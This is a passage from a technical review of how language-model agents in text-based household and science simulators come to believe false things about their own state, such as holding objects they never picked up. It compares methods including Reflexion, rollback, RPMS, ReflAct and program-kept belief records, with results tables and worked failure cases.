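where R(k) is the task reward in trial k. The reflector therefore earns its reward when the next attempt goes better, whether or not its diagnosis was correct. The reflection about the lamp on desk 1 would have earned full marks.

Llama-7b, a small open model, solved 9 percent of the 134 tasks as an untrained ReAct agent. Reflexion raised this only to 22 percent, so a model that starts this low seems to gain little from notes it writes to itself. With RetroAct, the model solved 83 percent in the first trial and 97 percent (130 tasks) by the end of ten rounds. Most of RetroAct's improvement over the untrained model came before any reflection.

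Feng and colleagues used the same failure categories as Shinn and colleagues but described them more fully. In hallucination, the agent tries to pick up items that are not there and "holds onto imaginary objects". In inefficient planning, it makes plans that lack common sense and misjudges the environment's feedback. An agent that reads "Nothing happens" as a successful pickup fits both categories. They concluded from the runs that training helped the agent keep track of where objects were.

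The trained agent still made the error. In a task to look at a bowl under a desk lamp, it went to shelf 6, where the game showed nothing, wrote that it had found a bowl, and tried to take it. Later it picked up a real bowl from a desk, walked past a lamp, and returned to the empty shelf. There it again wrote that it had found a bowl, apparently having forgotten the one it was already carrying.

The reflections stored from these attempts recorded that the agent had been stuck trying to take a bowl from shelf 6, and included advice to find a bowl first. They did not record that the shelf was empty. The agent succeeded on the sixth trial.

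### Going back a few steps instead of starting over

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, tested a method that returns the agent to an earlier point in the same attempt, since a full reset discards everything the agent did correctly. The system saves the environment and the agent's context before every action. A reviewer, another call to the same model, inspects the run when the agent asks for a rollback or when the scheduled interval of four to eight steps ends. If the reviewer approves a rollback, a selector looks for the latest saved point at which the cause of the failure is absent.

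The rollback returns the environment and the context to that point, which also removes any false statements the agent has written since then. A separate memory survives the rollback and holds the objective, facts about the environment, earlier progress and an analysis of the failure. It is supposed to exclude claims about the agent's current state, since the rollback may have made them false.

Yu and colleagues compared this method, Rollback-Induced Reflection, with ReAct and Reflexion on ALFWorld. Each method could take up to 50 steps per task, which Reflexion's two trials shared. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

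| Model | ReAct | Reflexion | Rollback-Induced Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 67.2 | 74.6 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8 | 77.6 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 96.3 | 97.0 | 99.3 |

With DeepSeek-V3, Reflexion did worse than ReAct alone. Reflexion's original result depended on many fresh attempts, but this test allowed only two. In the same setting, ReflAct, which has the agent state its situation before each action, reached 88.1 percent.

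Qwen3.8-27B, in the bottom row, solved about as many tasks in one attempt as GPT-3 did with reflections over 12 trials. It needed only about five rollbacks across a set of 134 tasks. ALFWorld now leaves little room to measure improvement in strong models, but its traces still show how a false belief can persist after an attempt to correct it.

### The towel and the cloth

In one failed run, DeepSeek-V3 had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It picked up a hand towel instead, took it to the sink and tried to clean it, but the game returned "Nothing happens". It got the same response when it tried to take a bar of soap, and again when it found the cloth it needed on the countertop and tried to take it.

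These failures had at least two causes, though they produced the same message. The agent could not take the soap or the cloth because its hand was full. The cleaning most likely failed because the game does not let the agent clean a hand towel. A full hand can't explain that failure, since state-changing actions in ALFWorld require the agent to hold the object.

The reviewer had instructions to suspect an unmet precondition first and to check the agent's own state. It did mention unmet preconditions, but wrongly attributed them to the sink and the soap rather than the agent's state. It concluded that the soap might not be usable and that the sink could not clean things, although the experiment's records contained 80 successful cleanings at a sink.

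The run went wrong in two further ways:

- The first two rollbacks returned to a point where the agent was still holding the towel. On the second, the selector counted the towel as progress worth keeping.
- The memory filled with false lessons. Four of its seven entries described the cloth, the very object the task required, as something the agent could not interact with.

The fourth rollback finally returned the agent to the start with an empty hand, and it picked up the towel again. Over 100 steps, it tried to clean the towel eight times and to take the cloth five times, and it never succeeded. At one point it wrote that cleaning had failed in earlier attempts and then tried again, which is a knowing violation.

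Yu and colleagues attribute the relapse partly to the memory, which discouraged the agent from using the cloth. That is plausible, but the agent had also picked up the towel in its first attempt, before it had that memory. Rerunning the task from the fourth rollback with an empty memory would test whether the memory contributed.

The agent's original mistake seems to have been missing the rule that it could carry only one object. This was not false possession either, since the agent kept trying to clean the towel and so apparently knew it was holding it. In its reflections, the agent then turned this mistake into false claims about the sink and the cloth. Those claims stayed in its memory for later attempts, in which its hand was empty and the cloth was within reach.

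An agent can recover from a wrong diagnosis. In ScienceWorld, a text environment for school science tasks, the same model saw a battery in the workshop, went to the bedroom and tried to pick the battery up there. The game replied that no known action matched the input, and the agent concluded that its wording was wrong. A later rollback, made for a different reason, returned it to the workshop, where the same command worked. Cui and colleagues class ScienceWorld among the games with informative feedback, but here the message led the agent to blame its wording even though the problem was that it was in the wrong room.

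Rollback is also easiest in a simulator such as ALFWorld, where the system can reset the game and replay the earlier commands. Yu and colleagues note that restoring a saved point cannot retract an email the agent has already sent.

### RPMS: letting a program keep track of the hand

Yuan and colleagues designed RPMS to prevent the failure within a single attempt. They describe a cycle in which an agent misjudges the state and takes an invalid action, the uninformative reply makes its picture of the state worse, and its next action fails too. RPMS adds three things to a ReAct agent's prompt.

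The first is a belief state that an ordinary program maintains:

b_t = (location, object in hand, open or closed containers, last seen position of each object)

After each step, the program uses fixed text patterns to update the belief state b_t from its previous value, the last action and the new observation. If the game confirms that the agent has picked up a mug, the program records the mug as the object in hand. The language model doesn't update b_t, so it can't add an imaginary object to it. The prompt then includes a line showing what the agent is holding, such as "Holding: nothing".

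RPMS also supplies a handwritten rule manual, which covers each action's preconditions and general advice. One piece of advice is that "Nothing happens" means a precondition was not met, and that the agent should work out which one.

The last addition is a memory of earlier runs on 140 training tasks. Of its 233 entries, 157 are lessons from failures. One records that the agent tried three times to take a potato from a countertop and got "Nothing happens". The attached rule is that the agent must be at the location and the container must be open. A countertop has no door, so only the first condition can apply. The rule lists possible causes because the reply gave no reason for the failure. Before using an entry, RPMS checks that it fits the current state of the agent's hand, so an agent that is carrying something does not receive advice recorded with an empty hand.

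With one attempt per task, RPMS raised the success rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 35.8 to 59.7 percent, that of Llama 3.1 70B from 72.4 to 88.1 percent, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 86.6 to 98.5 percent. Yuan and colleagues tested the rules and the memory separately on the smallest model:

| Version | All tasks | Move one object | Examine under a lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 35.8 | 33.3 | 55.6 |
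| Memory only | 41.0 | 70.8 | 11.1 |
| Rules only | 50.7 | 75.0 | 33.3 |
| Both | 59.7 | 79.2 | 66.7 |

The rules helped more than the memory. By itself, the memory lowered success on the lamp tasks from 55.6 to 11.1 percent, but there were only 18 of these tasks, so the drop is eight fewer successes. Switching off the check on what the agent was holding lowered the full system's score by 6 points, which suggests that advice for the wrong state noticeably hurts performance.

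The case for adding memory to rules is weaker than the totals suggest. Yuan and colleagues ran a statistical test comparing an earlier version of the combined system with the rules alone. The combined system solved 28 tasks that the rules alone did not, but failed 25 that the rules alone solved. The final version scored higher, but they did not repeat the test on it.

None of the tests removed only the "Holding" line, and none counted how often the agent falsely claimed to be holding an object. The results therefore do not show how much of the gain came from telling the agent what it was holding.

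Even with all this information in its prompt, the model misread failures during a successful run. Asked to put a hot apple in the fridge, the agent tried to open the fridge from the middle of the room. The game replied "Nothing happens", and the agent inferred that the fridge was already open. It then tried to take an apple from the fridge, got the same reply and concluded that there was no apple inside. When it went to the fridge seven steps later, it found the door closed. It completed the task only because its second wrong inference sent it to the countertop, where there were two apples.

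## ReflAct: stating the current situation before each action

Whereas RPMS tells the agent what it is holding, ReflAct, a prompting method, has the agent work this out and write it down before every action. Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) designed it after finding that ReAct agents often failed because their thoughts no longer matched the state of the environment. In one of their examples, an agent sets off to boil lead without picking it up.

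### Lead left on the table

The example comes from ScienceWorld, a text environment for school science tasks such as boiling a substance, growing a plant and mixing paint. It has ten rooms, and the agent in these tests can teleport between them. Tasks are scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Kim and colleagues used 211 tasks of 24 types and counted a task as solved at a score of 0.7 or more, because the game's own success flag sometimes appeared when the score was low.

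To boil lead, the agent has to find it, carry it to a heat source and heat it. A ReAct agent teleported to the workshop and looked around. It wrote that it saw a paper cup containing lead on the table, and continued, "Now that I have lead, I need to heat it". It then teleported without the cup to the foundry, which had a blast furnace, and failed the task.

ScienceWorld confirms a pickup by reporting that the object has moved to the inventory, and the agent had received no such report. Kim and colleagues take "have" to mean "am holding", which would make the thought a precondition hallucination. But the word could also mean "have found", in which case the agent left a step out of its plan.

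The false premise is easier to see in a similar run with tin. The agent found the tin in a metal pot in the workshop, went to the foundry without the pot, and tried to move it into the blast furnace there. The game replied that no known action matched the input. The agent wrote that it had made a mistake with the action, then issued the same command again.

A ReflAct agent with the same task also went to the foundry without the tin. After switching on the furnace, it wrote that the tin was still in the workshop, and went back for it. There it tried to move the pot straight to the furnace, failed, then picked the pot up and completed the task. The agent could recover because its reflections recorded the tin's location correctly, although they hadn't prevented the original mistake.

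### How a thought steers the next action

Kim and colleagues argue that once a ReAct agent's thought is in the context, the model relies mostly on that thought and much less on the longer history. A false statement in the thought could then outweigh a correct observation a few lines above it.

The researchers tested how thoughts affect the choice of action at one point in an ALFWorld task, using Llama-3.1-8B. The agent had to heat an apple and put it in the garbage can, and had just opened the microwave. Without a thought, the model gave heating a high probability but also gave some probability to putting something down or going elsewhere. Inserting a relevant thought shifted the probabilities further towards suitable actions, while inserting thoughts with incorrect or conflicting information made unsuitable actions more likely. Everything else in the context stayed the same, so the thoughts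 caused the shifts, but a single point in one task can't show how large the effect usually is.

For a broader measure, they used entropy, which is higher the more evenly the model spreads probability over the available actions:

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a),

where p(a) is the probability of action a and the sum runs over all actions. If the model is certain of one action, H is 0. If it splits its probability evenly among four actions, H is log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. Over 134 ALFWorld tasks, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. In natural logarithms, that is like going from an even choice among 3.4 actions to one among 1.35.

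Low entropy means that the model strongly favors one action, but not that the action is wrong. Suppose an agent in the workshop gives a 95 percent probability to picking up the cup of lead and 5 percent to leaving for the foundry. The entropy is about 0.20. Swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the entropy, but the agent will then probably leave the lead behind.

Part of the drop is also unsurprising, because thoughts often name the next action. The model therefore largely chooses the action while writing the thought, and the entropy of the action doesn't include uncertainty about which thought the model would write.

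Comparing failures task by task gives more direct evidence that thoughts can do harm. Even with GPT-4o, the ReAct agent failed some ALFWorld tasks that the agent without thoughts solved. Chance could account for some of these failures, since a small difference early in an episode can change its outcome. Thoughts still helped GPT-4o overall, as the success rates imply that it solved 114 of the 134 tasks with them and 102 without them.

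### The new instruction and its results

The ReAct agent's instruction was to think about its current condition, plan its future actions and then act. The ReflAct agent's instruction was to "reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal" and then act. Kim and colleagues also rewrote the worked example in the prompt. The ReAct agent in the example notes that it has found a spray bottle and needs to take it, while the ReflAct agent notes where it is, what it has found and how this brings it closer to its goal. The model writes the reflection and the action in a single call.

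The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Environment | No thoughts | ReAct | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ALFWorld | 76.1 | 85.1 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ALFWorld | 43.3 | 53.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ALFWorld | 53.7 | 81.3 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | 21.6 | 29.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4o | ScienceWorld | 50.2 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ScienceWorld | 21.8 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
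| Llama-3.1-70B | ScienceWorld | 46.4 | 53.1 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ScienceWorld | 14.2 | 27.5 | 33.2 |

On every ALFWorld task that ReflAct failed, at least one of the other two agents failed too. The gains were much smaller on ScienceWorld, where the lead example comes from. With GPT-4o, ReflAct solved about four more tasks there than ReAct.

The worked examples may explain some of the difference. In the ALFWorld example, the ReAct agent writes a thought before three of its six actions, while the ReflAct agent writes a reflection before all six. In the ScienceWorld examples, both agents write before every action. Some of the ALFWorld gain may come from writing more often rather than from writing about the state.

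Kim and colleagues also measured how often actions produced an error such as "Nothing happens", which they call the hallucinated action rate. ReflAct had a lower rate than ReAct on average across the four models. But the rate also includes badly worded commands and attempts made in the wrong place by an agent that knows where it is.

In one ReflAct run, the agent was holding a lettuce at a countertop and tried to cool it with the fridge, but the action failed. In its next reflection, the agent wrote that it was at the countertop and had to be at the fridge to cool the lettuce. It had also described its situation correctly before the failed action, but had overlooked what the action required. Writing down its location probably made the unmet requirement easier to find.

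### Describing the state is not enough

If agents failed only because they lost track of what they held, simply writing down the state should fix the problem. Kim and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on ALFWorld:

| What the agent writes before acting | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| A thought about the next action (ReAct) | 29.1 |
| Its state | 28.4 |
| The goal | 20.9 |
| Its state and the goal | 29.9 |
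| Its state, the goal and a thought about the next action | 39.6 |
| A reflection on its state in relation to the goal (ReflAct) | 60.5 |

Describing the current state alone did no better than ReAct, and on ScienceWorld all four variants did worse than ReAct. This is probably because a plain description doesn't draw attention to what is missing. An agent trying to boil lead may write that it is in the workshop with empty hands and still leave for the foundry. If it also has to relate its empty hands to its goal, it is more likely to notice that it needs to pick up the cup.

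A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *SGG-ReflAct*, Jung and Jung (2026) had a model divide each task into four sub-goals before the agent began. On ScienceWorld, giving this plan to a ReflAct agent running on Llama-3.1-8B raised its success rate by only 1.9 percentage points. Telling the agent to reflect on its state in relation to the current sub-goal, instead of the final goal, added another 6.1 points.

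The source of the state descriptions also seems to matter. When Kim and colleagues replaced the agent's thoughts with state descriptions from WKM, a separately trained model, performance fell. They attribute this to incorrect guidance from WKM.

### A written belief state in a bomb-defusal game

The idea of an explicit record predates ReflAct. In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023), three agents searched five connected rooms for five bombs. To defuse a bomb, the agents had to cut its coloured wires in the right order. Each agent had cutters for only two of the three colours and saw only the room it was in, so the agents had to share information by message.

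The agents could look back only at the rules and the previous two rounds. In one version, each agent also kept a written belief state, which listed the connections between rooms, each player's location and tools, and what the agent knew about each bomb. The researchers supplied the initial belief state, and the agents updated it after every observation.

| Team | Valid actions | Rounds to finish |
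|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.8% | 28.3 |
| GPT-4 with belief state | 86.1% | 12.3 |

Invalid actions fell from 28.2 to 13.9 percent of the total. Both teams defused every bomb, but the team with belief states needed fewer than half as many rounds. These are averages over only three trials.

Typical invalid actions were moving to a non-adjacent room and using a cutter the agent did not have. The agents' instructions listed the room connections and tools, so if an agent assumed it had the cutter, it was hallucinating a precondition. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents overlooked these details because the details were far from the question at the end of the prompt. The belief state repeated them close to where the agent chose its action.

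Li and colleagues use "hallucination" for a different group of errors, such as searching for a bomb that the team had already defused or stating the wire order of a bomb that nobody had inspected. They describe the resulting actions as valid but infeasible, so the drop in invalid actions doesn't measure these errors.

A closer measure comes from questions they asked the agents during the game about what the agents knew, such as whether an agent knew the wire order of a certain bomb. Human annotators checked the answers against the full record. GPT-4 answered 80.0 percent of the questions correctly without the belief state and 97.2 percent with it.

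### A record that a program keeps

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, September 2026) uses an ordinary program with fixed rules to update a record of the observed state, as RPMS does. The agent can query this record without using up a step.

Unlike RPMS, the program also estimates where unseen objects might be. In ALFWorld, it begins with equal probabilities for every place where the game could have put the object. When the agent searches a place and doesn't find the object, the program sets that place's probability to zero and rescales the rest:

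b′(r) = b(r) / (1 − b(x)),

where x is the place just searched and r is any other place.

In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can. The egg could be in any of seven places, each with a probability of about 0.14. After searching the fridge, three countertops and the microwave, the agent had only the sink and the garbage can left, at 0.5 each, and it found the egg in the garbage can. In a run without these estimates, the same model spent all 30 steps searching elsewhere, including places where the game never puts eggs.

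This example shows the agent searching better, not having fewer false beliefs about what it is holding. To separate the two effects, Kumar and colleagues tested a memory-only version that reported what the agent had observed but gave no estimates for unseen objects. With Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, memory alone helped in some settings, but the full belief record consistently did better. Much of the benefit therefore came from information about places the agent had not yet searched, including the game's placement rules.

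### What keeps the record true

ReflAct does not check reflections against the environment, and a false reflection enters the context just as a false thought does. The worked example in ReflAct's own ScienceWorld prompt contains a false reflection. The agent pours blue paint into a glass cup on a table and then writes that it is "now holding it", but it never picked up the cup, and one step earlier it had written that it was holding nothing.

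GPT-4o-mini wrote the reflections in these examples. The mistake does no harm in the example, because the game lets the agent pour and mix the paint without holding the cup. But it shows the agent the kind of claim that ReflAct should prevent. Rerunning the tasks with a corrected example would show whether agents copy the mistake.

Stricter formats don't remove the problem either. *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) has agents write their beliefs in a symbolic language with a fixed syntax, and reports that this substantially reduced hallucinations but did not eliminate them.

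An error in the record may also make later updates worse. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) assumes in its mathematical model that a very uncertain agent makes larger updating errors the further its belief is from the truth.

A record kept by a program won't include imaginary objects as long as the program reads the environment's replies correctly. But a program can still give bad advice if its rules about actions are wrong. In the egg task, Kumar and colleagues also used a program called WALL-E, which checks actions before the agent carries them out. When the agent tried to heat the egg from beside the garbage can, WALL-E blocked the action and told it to put the egg in the microwave first. But to heat an egg in ALFWorld, the agent has to be at the microwave and holding the egg. The agent followed the advice, failed twice to heat the egg, and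 succeeded only after taking it out again, a detour of six steps.

Even a correct statement in the prompt doesn't guarantee a correct action. In *MetaAct*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents written lessons from earlier failures, such as to focus on the thermometer before the object to be tested. On ScienceWorld, agents still broke the rules in 70 percent of episodes, the same share as without the lessons. When a program blocked the forbidden actions, the share fell to zero.

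### Tests on newer models

Three studies from autumn 2026 tested ReflAct again: Jung and Jung's, the MetaAct study, and *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes using a separate model call to check whether a goal is ready. The table compares their ALFWorld success rates with the original ones, all on 134 tasks.

| Model | Study | No thoughts | ReAct | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
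| GPT-4o | Kim and colleagues | 76.1 | 85.1 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o | Jung and Jung | 78.4 | 80.6 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4o | Liu and colleagues | 67.2 | 85.1 | 93.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Kim and colleagues | 21.6 | 29.1 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jung and Jung | 28.4 | 29.9 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Liu and colleagues | 69.4 | 81.3 | 86.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Liu and colleagues | 71.6 | 84.3 | 86.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | Zhao, Wang and colleagues | 79.9 | 85.1 | 71.6 |

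The gain with GPT-4o was similar in each study, at eight or nine points. Jung and Jung, who wrote their own code for the agents, found a gain of only 6 points with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 31 in the original study.

On ScienceWorld, a ReflAct agent using Llama-3.1-8B solved none of the nine boiling tasks. Its share of invalid actions rose from 14.5 percent in the first third of an episode to 44.1 percent in the middle third and 71.4 percent in the last. Agents that are already stuck tend to repeat failed commands, which would push up the later figures. Still, writing a reflection at every step did not keep this small model's actions consistent with the state of its environment. With reflections on sub-goals, the same model solved 55.6 percent of the boiling tasks.

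Among the newer models, the gain was 5 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 2 points, or three tasks, for DeepSeek-V3.2. With DeepSeek-V4-flash, ReflAct did worse than an agent that wrote no thoughts. All methods in that comparison shared one planner prompt, so ReflAct may have run without the worked examples that Kim and colleagues wrote for it. On ScienceWorld, the same model solved 16.7 percent of tasks without thoughts, 13.3 percent with ReflAct and 5 percent with ReAct.

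Results outside these two games were also mixed. On AppWorld, where agents write code to do everyday tasks in simulated apps, Liu and colleagues found that ReflAct did worse than ReAct in three of six comparisons.

Neither method helps stronger models much on these games. Kumar and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved most ALFWorld and ScienceWorld tasks without help, and that a belief record mainly saved it a few steps. Sonnet had more trouble in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent sees only the cells in its field of view. Access to the belief record helped it substantially there, but checking its actions before it took them made little difference, probably because it rarely attempted an invalid one.

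## Household simulators: plans checked against formal rules

In the examples so far, a reader had to go through the transcript to decide whether a precondition was met. With some household simulators, a program can check this instead. These simulators store the state of the house as a list of facts, such as "the freezer is closed", and each action's preconditions and effects as formal rules. If a plan takes food from the freezer without opening it, the program can compare the rule with the facts and find that the precondition is unmet.

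The check proves that the action could not have worked, but not why the model planned it.

### How a program classifies a failed plan

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, built such a checker for two simulators. VirtualHome represents household activities as sequences of simple actions, such as walking, grabbing and opening. BEHAVIOR's tasks are longer, averaging 14.6 actions against 8.8 in VirtualHome, and its preconditions are stricter. The researchers tested 18 language models, all now several generations old.

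In the planning test, the model receives the goal, the starting state of the relevant objects and the names of the available actions. It writes the whole plan at once, with no observations between actions, so it has to predict how each action changes the house.

The program first rejects plans that break the required format or contain unknown names. It then goes through the remaining plans one action at a time:

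1. If the object's properties rule out the action, such as slicing a carving knife, the program records an affordance error.
2. If the action's effect already holds, such as opening a carton that is open, it records an additional step.
3. If the preconditions hold, it carries out the action and moves on.
4. If a precondition fails, it looks back through the earlier states. If the precondition never held, the plan has a missing step. If it held earlier, the plan has a wrong order.

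For example, an agent can release a book only while holding it. If the plan never picks up the book, a step is missing. If the plan picks up the book, puts it on a table and then releases it, the order is wrong.

The table gives the share of plans with each error.

| Error | GPT-4o, VirtualHome (%) | GPT-4o, BEHAVIOR (%) | All 18 models, VirtualHome (%) | All 18 models, BEHAVIOR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
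| Missing step | 15.1 | 36.0 | 9.2–41.6 | 6.0–54.0 |
| Wrong order | 0.3 | 9.0 | 0.0–4.6 | 0.0–15.0 |
| Affordance error | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0–9.8 | 0.0–12.0 |
| Additional step | 2.3 | 0.0 | 1.3–8.2 | 0.0–15.0 |
| Nonexistent object or action | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0–34.1 | 0.0–15.0 |

The early reasoning model o1-preview had the lowest rate of missing steps on BEHAVIOR, at 6 percent. It completed 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 47 percent for GPT-4o.

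These rates understate how many errors the plans contained, because the program stops at the first action it can't carry out. Llama 3 70B had the fewest missing steps in VirtualHome, but 22 percent of its plans had already failed the checks on names and on the number of objects per action, and some of those plans may have lacked steps too.

### Which of these errors are false claims about the state

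Missing steps are the hardest to classify. In one VirtualHome task, the food was in a freezer that the starting state listed as closed, and the model planned to take the food out without opening the freezer. If the model took the freezer to be open, this was a precondition hallucination. If it lacked the rule that the agent must open a closed freezer first, this was a rule error. If it had both facts right but left out the step, this was a planning error. The model wrote only a plan, so its output doesn't show which error it made.

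Rule errors were probably common because the prompts gave little detail about what each action required, so the models had to infer the rest from everyday knowledge. The requirements also differ between the two simulators. BEHAVIOR requires the agent to hold a cleaning tool before it cleans something, while VirtualHome doesn't check for one before washing.

Li and colleagues also tested knowledge of the rules directly by having the models write out the preconditions and effects of actions. They scored these against rules written by experts, with lower scores for missing or wrong conditions. No model scored above 49 out of 100 on VirtualHome or 70 on BEHAVIOR.

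Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain all the errors, though. In a related BEHAVIOR test, models listed intermediate states instead of actions and kept overlooking closed containers, even when the prompt warned them about this.

Steps in the wrong order can mean that the model has lost track of the state. In one plan, the agent picks up soap, drops it and then tries to clean a cabinet as if still holding it. This error resembles the imaginary objects in ALFWorld, but it could also come from poor sequencing.

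Additional steps can also involve a false premise. A carton needs opening only if it is closed, so a model that plans to open it twice may have failed to account for the first opening. Or it may have copied every goal into its plan without checking which were already met.

Affordance errors are mostly rule errors because they concern what an object allows. Using a nonexistent object is a precondition hallucination if the prompt showed that the object was absent. The category that covers nonexistent objects also includes invented actions, such as "pour" in a setting that doesn't offer it, which are rule errors.

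### HEAL: instructions that don't match the room

The instructions in these tests matched the house, but *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) altered the benchmark's prompts to create mismatches. It used the benchmark's goal-interpretation test, in which a model reads an instruction and a list of objects with their states, then writes formal goals such as "book inside carton". The model doesn't plan or act.

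They made four kinds of change:

- **Distractor added:** the instruction mentions an object that isn't in the room. For example, it asks the agent to put books on a shelf without bumping into the printer, but there is no printer.
- **Synonym used:** the instruction mentions a bucket, but the object list calls it a pail.
- **Required object removed:** the instruction is to put books into a carton, but the list no longer includes any books.
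- **Task and scene in conflict:** objects from an unrelated scene replace the whole list, so the agent might have to wash clothes in a room with only a table, a cupboard and a plate.

This produced 2,574 prompts, which the researchers gave to 12 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and several small open models.

They used two scores for invented objects. The first, CHAIR, is the share of all objects in the model's output that are not on the list. If the output names five objects and one is absent, the score is 20 percent. The second, POPE, starts from the absent objects:

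POPE score = (absent objects that the output names) / (all absent objects tested).

If the researchers removed two objects and the output still names one, the score is 50 percent. The metric is close to a false positive rate for the precondition that an object exists. The table gives the POPE scores on VirtualHome for five of the models.

| Model | Distractor (%) | Synonym (%) | Object removed (%) | Conflict (%) |
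|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 60.5 | 27.4 | 36.6 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.0 | 21.8 | 46.7 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o | 3.5 | 27.0 | 31.1 | 60.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.2 | 36.6 | 45.5 | 40.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 20.1 |

The larger models mostly ignored distractors, but nearly all the models often used required objects that weren't in the room. In a laundry task where both the soap and the washing machine were missing, one model left out the soap but still included the machine in its plan.

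Rates were lower on BEHAVIOR, where GPT-4o named 9.9 percent of the absent objects in the conflict condition and Claude 3.5 Sonnet named none. BEHAVIOR's instructions closely match the formal goals, while VirtualHome's instructions describe tasks such as writing an email and leave the model to work out which objects it needs.

Chakraborty and colleagues report hallucination rates up to 40 times those of the unaltered prompts. GPT-4o's CHAIR score on VirtualHome rose by nearly that factor in the conflict condition, from 1.0 to 36.8 percent. These ratios depend heavily on the small starting figures. For Qwen-14B on BEHAVIOR, the score rose from 0.41 to 63.1 percent, a factor of more than 150.

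Some scored hallucinations don't involve an error about what was in the room. One model turned the warning about the printer into a goal of not touching it. This counted as a hallucination, although the agent couldn't violate the goal because the room had no printer. In the synonym condition, a model wrote "bucket" in one goal and "pail" in the next. A program that looks for exact names would fail on this, but the model seems to have identified the room's contents correctly. The last two conditions come closest to precondition hallucination.

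### Noticing that an object is missing

Some models mentioned the mismatch but continued anyway. When a small reasoning model was asked to do laundry in the room with the table, cupboard and plate, it wrote that the washing machine "isn't listed, which is a problem", but then assumed that the machine was part of the scene.

The model treated the list as incomplete rather than overlooking it. This is a precondition hallucination if the list covers everything in the room, but an unsupported assumption if it covers only some objects. Stating in the prompt that the list is complete would remove the doubt, and comparing results with and without that statement would measure its effect.

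A model that doesn't invent the missing object can still set a goal that makes no sense. One model, told to turn on a washing machine that wasn't there, set the goal of turning on the shower. Another wrote that there was no cat to pick up, then chose to pick up a pair of trousers.

The right response in the conflict condition is to refuse or return no goals. Among outputs without invented objects, Gemini 2.0 Flash did this 74 percent of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 66 percent and Llama-3.3-70B 19 percent. When only some of the required objects were missing, the rates fell to 20, 6 and 7 percent. A completely unsuitable room seems easier to recognize than a suitable one with something missing.

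### Telling the model what is missing

Chakraborty and colleagues tried two kinds of feedback on three small models. They either told the model only that its answer was inconsistent with the scene and should be revised, or named the objects that the scene didn't contain. The table gives the POPE scores on VirtualHome.

| Model | Condition | No feedback (%) | General feedback (%) | Missing objects named (%) |
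|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Object removed | 36.6 | 30.9 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Conflict | 66.5 | 59.1 | 25.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Object removed | 46.6 | 43.0 | 19.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Conflict | 66.8 | 60.6 | 34.7 |
| Qwen-14B | Object removed | 47.6 | 41.2 | 17.4 |
| Qwen-14B | Conflict | 70.7 | 55.4 | 42.4 |

General feedback helped only a little, since the model still had to find its own mistake. Feedback that named the objects worked much better, but it requires a source outside the model for what the room contains. In a simulator, a program can get this information by comparing two lists. Even with this feedback, the models named between a quarter and two fifths of the absent objects in the conflict condition.

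In a smaller test with distractors, the researchers gave three models that can process images a picture of the room, a text description or both. The models made fewer errors when they had both. Qwen-VL-7B, for example, named 31.8 percent of the distractors with only the picture, 30.3 percent with only the text and 24.4 percent with both.

### Looking for unmet preconditions after a failure

An agent that acts in the house can also wait for an action to fail and then look for the cause. Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents* using TEACh, a benchmark in which an agent reads a conversation about a household task and then carries out the task in a simulated home.

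Earlier systems for this benchmark had the rules written into their programs. This one instead relies on a language model's judgment, which saves experts from having to write rules for each environment. The model first writes a plan made up of subgoals, such as picking up a cup. If a subgoal fails, recovery proceeds in stages:

1. The model decides whether the subgoal matters. If not, the agent skips it.
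2. The model looks for unmet preconditions and writes steps to satisfy them. The agent carries out these steps and tries the subgoal again.
3. If the model finds no missing steps, it looks for a workaround, such as using a different knife.
4. If the agent finishes the plan without completing the task, the model compares the task with the final scene and suggests what is still missing.

The model receives a record of the relevant objects observed so far, their properties and what the agent is holding. The simulator supplies the facts in this record, so errors in recognizing objects don't affect the results.

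With GPT-4o, recovery raised the share of completed tasks from 24.9 to 36.5 percent on the "seen" part of the benchmark and from 22.1 to 31.2 percent on the "unseen" part. Removing only the precondition stage lowered the "seen" result to 32.0 percent.

The model labelled 93 percent of the subgoals that reached this stage as having unmet preconditions, but only 14 percent of the subgoals at this stage then succeeded. The 93 percent is the model's own judgment, and no formal rule confirmed it. The low success rate doesn't show that the judgment was usually wrong, either. Farag and colleagues examined 30 subgoals that still failed after the agent had carried out the suggested steps:

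- In 16 cases, the agent couldn't find the object it needed.
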